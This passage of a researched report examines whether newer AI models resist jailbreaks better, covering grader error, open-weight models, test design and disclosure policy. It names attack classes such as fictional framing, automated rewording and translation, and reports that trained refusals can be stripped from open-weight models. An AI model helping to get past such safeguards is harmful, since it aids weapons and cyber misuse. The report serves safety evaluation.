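Grok's progress between versions was just as uneven. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the expert's universal biology jailbreaks fell from ten to none, but there was no such improvement in the other four areas, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5.

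The zeros are weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgments of 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and not qualify as universal. Ten attacks did qualify on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be that evenly spread, but the graders may still have missed some universal biology jailbreaks.

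Other testers have also had more success with biology. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. That is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and some of the information may have been harmless. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra were slightly easier to break on biological misuse than on chemical misuse, though the biology test may be harder. Biology is better defended than most subjects against people who want reliable help with a long project, but people can still get single answers.

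Hacking skills have many legitimate uses, which helps explain the weaker protection in cybersecurity but not the weak protection against nuclear weapons requests. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical requests agreed that the nuclear ones were clearly aimed at misuse, yet Google's system blocked none of them at the outset. The experts were less sure about some of the requests on chemicals and explosives, which overlap more with industry and teaching. Developers may worry less about nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. If so, the gap in protection reflects their priorities more than the difficulty of blocking such requests.

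### Models that anyone can download

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI policy research organization GovAI, identifies five kinds of safeguard. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, control who has access, and test it before release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can use all five. Once it publishes the parameters, it can no longer monitor use or control access, and users can undo the refusal training.

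According to AISI, basic techniques easily remove trained refusals from open-weight models. Users can also switch off any filters that come with the model, and the developer can't repair a weakness in copies already downloaded. AISI had seen much less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones, even in academic research. According to a written summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. That figure depends heavily on the closed system used for comparison, because AISI broke some poorly defended closed models about as quickly as open ones.

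The best recent example is FAR.AI's May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They could reuse a single fixed attack on many different requests. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard and the sample answers behind its grading. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests and mostly found them scientifically sound. This suggests that a coerced open model can discuss these subjects competently, though it doesn't establish that the model's answers were right.

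Publishing a model's parameters does not by itself make it this easy to break by prompting. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, resisted some kinds of prompting fairly well in the studies that compared levels of reasoning. DeepSeek could train its next model to refuse more reliably, which would make it harder to misuse through prompting alone. Better training would do much less to stop people who can alter the model to remove its refusals, and they can share the altered version with people who lack that skill.

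Mistakes made before release are also more serious when the developer cannot recall the model. SecureBio found that biology refusals were missing from an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI restored them. Had OpenAI already published that version's parameters, it could have released a better one, but people who had downloaded the first could have kept using it.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have to consider what a model could do without its refusals. When OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, it tested this by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of capability for biological risk. A jailbreak can't undermine this kind of argument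 for releasing a model, because the argument doesn't depend on refusals. But it becomes harder to make as open models get more capable. Filtering the training data might help, since removing a model's refusals doesn't alone give it knowledge it never acquired.

The difference in access complicates comparisons between open and closed models. For the safety index it launched in December 2026, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reasonably represents what a motivated attacker would face, but a closed model may score better only because its developer's filters were running. The gap between the two scores therefore can't show which model was better trained to refuse.

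### The weakest model and the value of delay

FAR.AI argues that the security of all these systems depends greatly on the weakest capable models that people can access, because an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. A public ranking might even help attackers choose. AISI, however, argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models still provide time to prepare.

These arguments are compatible because an attacker can get help from the most capable model they can break, so protecting a better model denies them only what it can do beyond that. If Fable 5 could help a bomb-maker no more than Grok 4.5, its safeguards would protect Anthropic from blame without making anyone much safer. If it is far ahead of every model that is easy to break, its safeguards matter a great deal.

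Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The official who told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos was arguing the opposite, that Mythos was dangerous because it was ahead. Both could be right, but about different tasks, since a model may be far ahead of others at hacking and barely ahead at chemistry.

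How long safeguards delay access to dangerous abilities depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In December 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate that they were four to eight months behind. If the same lag applies to dangerous abilities, protecting the leading closed models delays access by only about that long. The delay is shorter if a closed rival with weak safeguards catches up first. Attackers must still bypass the safeguards of whichever model catches up, but this took little skill with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

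A delay of four to eight months could be very useful in cybersecurity. A company can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have a model as good, although many organizations are slow to install fixes. The same delay probably helps less in biology, where developing vaccines or improving disease surveillance can take years.

FAR.AI acknowledges that an attacker who keeps trying different closed models may give up, settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention to get caught. That is a reason to protect even models whose abilities are available elsewhere. But the risk of being caught offers no protection when the attacker's next choice is an open-weight model on a private computer, where no provider is watching.

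The weakest-model problem looks fixable for closed models. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use defenses against each class. It therefore proposed a minimum standard built from those defenses, which governments could require when they buy AI systems. If Google and SpaceXAI met it, attackers would lose two easy options. They would still have the open-weight models already public, so the standard would help most with abilities those models don't yet have.

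## What tests across model generations would settle the question

The products in published comparisons between model generations nearly always differ in more than the model. Companies usually change the filters and the default thinking time when they release a successor, and often the test as well. OpenAI, for example, made its cybersecurity safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6 Sol, so testers would learn little about the underlying models by comparing the finished products. To learn why a newer model refuses more, testers have to change the model, filters, thinking time and test one at a time.

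### The design

The test would use fixed versions of at least three successive models from one developer. With only two, a single unusual release could look like a trend. All the models would receive the same harmful requests, drawn both from subjects the developer guards closely and from subjects it doesn't. They would also receive harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report refusals of harmless requests on shared benchmarks.

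Testers would combine the harmful requests with two sets of attacks, one old and one fresh. The old attacks would be those known before the developer trained the newest model. Independent testers would write the fresh attacks, spending the same number of hours and attempts on each model, and would then run every fresh attack on all the models. If they used only attacks that had broken one particular model, that model would look worse than the rest.

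Giving one attack more attempts than another can change which appears more effective. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of attack on Vicuna, an old open-weight model. Automated rewording initially beat fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points, but it lost by 50 points after the researchers limited both to five answers per request and cut the rewording from five separate searches to one.

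Testers would run each model at several levels of reasoning effort. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that lowering reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change a score, and that evaluators don't always report the setting. OpenAI already shows GPT-5.6's performance as a curve across levels of effort, and it could do the same for jailbreak resistance. Testers would also run each model with its outside filters on and off, which only the developer can arrange for a closed model. Subject experts would compare each answer with the same model's answer without safeguards, to account for the jailbreak tax.

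Each of the closest published tests has some of these parts. Timm and colleagues used the same requests, attacks and graders on successive Claude, GPT and Grok models, but the attacks were all static and the companies' filters were always on. They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 at its second-highest reasoning setting but screened its successor, Fable 5, at medium. OpenAI's multi-turn test left the filters off and used adaptive attackers, but OpenAI had developed the attackers itself.

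### Measuring effort as well as refusals

A refusal rate doesn't show how long a determined person would need to get past the safeguards. Two documents from 2025 suggest how to measure that.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps: state what the safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants third parties to gather the evidence or check the developer's own, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions where necessary. The first step is especially important for comparing generations, because a developer that never states its requirement can change what counts as a failure from one model to the next.

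*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the process for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here, experts choose a representative set of harmful requests, and paid attackers try to get as many answered as they can. The developer plots the number of requests each attacker has fulfilled against the hours spent, and scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The attackers own no shares in the company. Apart from routine repairs, the developer doesn't train on their attempts, so the safeguards don't become adapted to these attackers.

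To avoid repeatedly interrupting the test, the developer tells attackers when it would have banned their accounts instead of banning them. It also adds a penalty to their recorded time, based on how long a separate team needed to get around a ban.

Clymer and colleagues then convert the hours into risk. Suppose someone planning an attack makes Q requests a day when nothing gets in the way, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

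P_with(r/Q + E(r)) = P_without(r/Q)

where P_with and P_without are the chances of carrying out the attack after that many days, with and without safeguards. At 10 requests a day, for example, 200 requests take 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days, the person has the same chance after 60 days that they would otherwise have had after 20, and may well have given up by then. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false and that its parameters are highly uncertain.

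The risk estimate may be unreliable, but E(r) is useful by itself. Testers could measure it for each model generation with the filters on and off, which would show how much of any added delay came from the model and how much from the filters.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer's old model refused 60% of a set of jailbreak attempts, and its new model refuses 90%. The new model also has filters, which the old one lacked, and thinks for longer. Testers rerun both models under matched conditions and record the share of attempts that the model refuses or the filters block.

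| Attacks | Filters | Thinking | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | On | Long | not tested | 90% |
| Old | Off | Long | not tested | 80% |
| Old | Off | Short | 60% | 75% |
| Fresh | Off | Short | 55% | 61% |

The new model appears to be 30 points better than the old one on old attacks. Switching off its filters reduces that gain by 10 points, and shortening its thinking reduces it by another 5. Under the same conditions as the old model, it is then 15 points better on old attacks but only 6 points better on fresh ones. The 9-point difference comes from familiarity with the old attacks, and the remaining 6 points come from training that also helps against new ones.

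This split depends partly on the order of the steps, because filters and longer thinking may stop some of the same attacks. Suppose the new model scores 88% on old attacks with filters on and short thinking. If the testers shorten the thinking first, the score drops 2 points, then another 13 when they remove the filters. If they remove the filters first, it drops 10 points, then another 5 when they shorten the thinking. They should therefore run every combination and report the range.

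The 6 points attributed to training also combine the effects of two changes, since the new model is more capable than the old one and has had different safety training. The developer could separate these effects by giving the new model the old safety training and testing the result. That would be the most direct test of the early expectation that smarter models would recognize what the user was trying to do and refuse.

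A difference of 6 points is also hard to measure. With 400 independent attempts in each cell of the table, the 95% margin of error is almost 7 points either way, so the true gain could be zero. With 2,000 attempts per cell, the margin falls to about 3 points, and using the same requests on both models would usually narrow it further.

### What each view predicts

If better reasoning stops jailbreaks, each generation should refuse more new attacks than the last, even with the filters off. Refusals should rise in subjects developers have neglected as well as in those they guard, and longer thinking should help every model, especially later ones. A more capable model given the old safety training should keep much of the gain. If refusal rates stayed flat across three generations of models given that same training, while their capabilities grew, it would be hard to believe that better reasoning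 explains the improvement.

People who trust added safeguards should expect the complete system to take more hours to break in each generation, even for testers with new attacks. The gains should be largest in the subjects the filters cover. Results with the filters off could stay the same, since this view doesn't require the model itself to improve. The view would be less plausible if developers kept adding safeguards and independent testers still got through in about the same time.

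The view that jailbreaks will keep working is harder to test. No result could refute the claim that some jailbreak exists, because a failed search only puts an upper limit on how common jailbreaks are. A testable version is that independent testers with a realistic budget will break the complete system in every generation, and that the hours they need will level off or fall as their tools improve. The share of old attacks that models block would rise toward 100%, but they would barely improve against new ones. If three generations in a row withstood well-funded testers for months, that would be strong evidence against this view.

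A new model could refuse more attacks than the old one and still give attackers more help if its jailbreak tax is smaller. In the invented example, fresh attacks succeed 45% of the time on the old model and 39% on the new one. If jailbroken answers keep 70% of their normal quality on the old model and 95% on the new one, the average help per attempt rises from about 32% of the normal level to 37%.

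### When the grader is wrong

Changing the grader could produce a shift nearly as large as the 30 points in the example. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight AI graders sorted the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Depending on the grader, the share labeled as something other than a refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

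The three lowest compliance figures came from small models of the kind researchers run on their own machines to save money. These graders often labeled harmful answers as evasive when they were written as stories or history lessons. On a second set of 900 responses, one of them found no compliance, yet it agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader on 78% of the set. Most of those responses were refusals, which are easy to recognize, so the grader could agree on most of the set without detecting any compliant answers. Even without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate on each set was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest.

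Cruder grading methods can instead overstate how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time under a grader that looked for specific and convincing help. Of the 50 answers from Vicuna that the researchers reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English.

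Using one grader throughout doesn't solve the problem if it makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express this in a formula. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of successes the grader catches, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

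Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the grader catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. They therefore recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each model.

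If people label a sample of the responses, testers can estimate both error rates and correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that rearranges the same formula:

estimated true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In one case, about 200 labeled examples were enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, provided the test set was very large. The correction doesn't work for a grader that never records a success, because its true and false positive rates are both zero.

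In FAR.AI's validation work, the automated graders agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses, but they counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Correcting for those error rates would raise the invented success rates of 45% and 39% to about 58% and 50%. Both models would then be more vulnerable than they seemed, and the new model's advantage would grow from 6 points to about 8.

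That lead would disappear if the graders missed 34% of successes on the new model and still 23.6% on the old one. A gap of this size is realistic, since FAR.AI's graders missed about three times as large a share of successes in biology as in cybersecurity. FAR.AI balanced part of its sample by the graders' verdicts, so these error rates wouldn't carry over exactly to another test.

Human labels aren't perfect either. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human judgments. On one set of 400 responses, the best grader agreed with people 92.3% of the time, but the people had sometimes disagreed with each other. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person relabeled 618 responses, most of them chosen because automated grading had struggled with them. That person judged that the grader had missed 31% of the successes,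 but with no second labeler, some of those disagreements may be the person's own mistakes. The cross-generation test would need at least two people to label each sampled answer, and subject experts to judge accuracy, because FAR.AI's labelers were not experts.

### Why this evidence is scarce

Outsiders need old attacks, old models and permission to publish to run such a test, and they usually lack at least one. Confidentiality agreements cover many of the best attacks. AI Frontiers reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. A participant therefore can't supply last year's jailbreaks for a public retest, and may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

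Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by criteria the researchers never see. They have a reason to favor their own models, because they like to advertise that outside testers failed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article with Adam Gleave, sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Even invited evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026).

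OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It often has good reason to change its tests. For example, it retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on both, so the tests could no longer distinguish between them. But unless OpenAI also runs each new test on the original versions of its older models, nobody can trace progress over several generations.

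Those original versions are hard to get. In August 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety card for an updated GPT-5.6, with its own jailbreak tests, so one model name covered more than one version. OpenAI also says its scores for older models may come from versions later than the original releases. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't test it. Open-weight models would be the easiest place to start, since anyone who kept a copy can still test it, although the results might not apply to the more capable closed models.

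### Proposals for sharing more, and reasons for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed four changes that developers could make right away. Confidentiality agreements would still cover prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set waiting period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. Each developer would publish its criteria for severity, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert. Developers would accept reports all year on a wide range of harms and regularly share jailbreak data with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share such data.

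In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports, grade them on one scale and notify every affected developer at once. It would later publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Earlier, in September 2025, AISI examined how far such cybersecurity practices could apply to AI safeguards. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

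Some of this already exists for cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may report the jailbreaks to other developers, and may publish them after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also support Anthropic's draft severity scale and want equivalents for other kinds of catastrophic harm.

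A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports could help test whether newer models are harder to break, since its staff could run the archived attacks on each new model. Its statistics wouldn't show this, because the number of reports depends on how many people are looking.

Testers have good reasons to keep the attacks private. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that powerful ones are unsafe to post openly before the vulnerabilities are fixed. Publication also lets developers train on the test. According to the trade association techUK (2024), AISI planned from the start to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and to publish only selected results. Because developers could also train on any attacks they had already seen, testers would need a new set for each generation and would have to run it on the older models too.

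Google objects to disclosure programs for a different reason, saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Instead of a disclosure program, Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, but the two found that the feedback forms gave them no way to describe a jailbreak method.

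Much of the information needed to compare results is harmless to publish. Bin Safi recommends that researchers report eight things with any jailbreak rate, including the exact grader, its full instructions and the number of responses it put in each category. Testers could also publish the hours they spent, the number of attempts, the thinking settings and whether the filters were on, and leave the prompts with a body such as AISI. Outsiders could then check the calculations, but they would have to trust that body on whether the attacks were any good.
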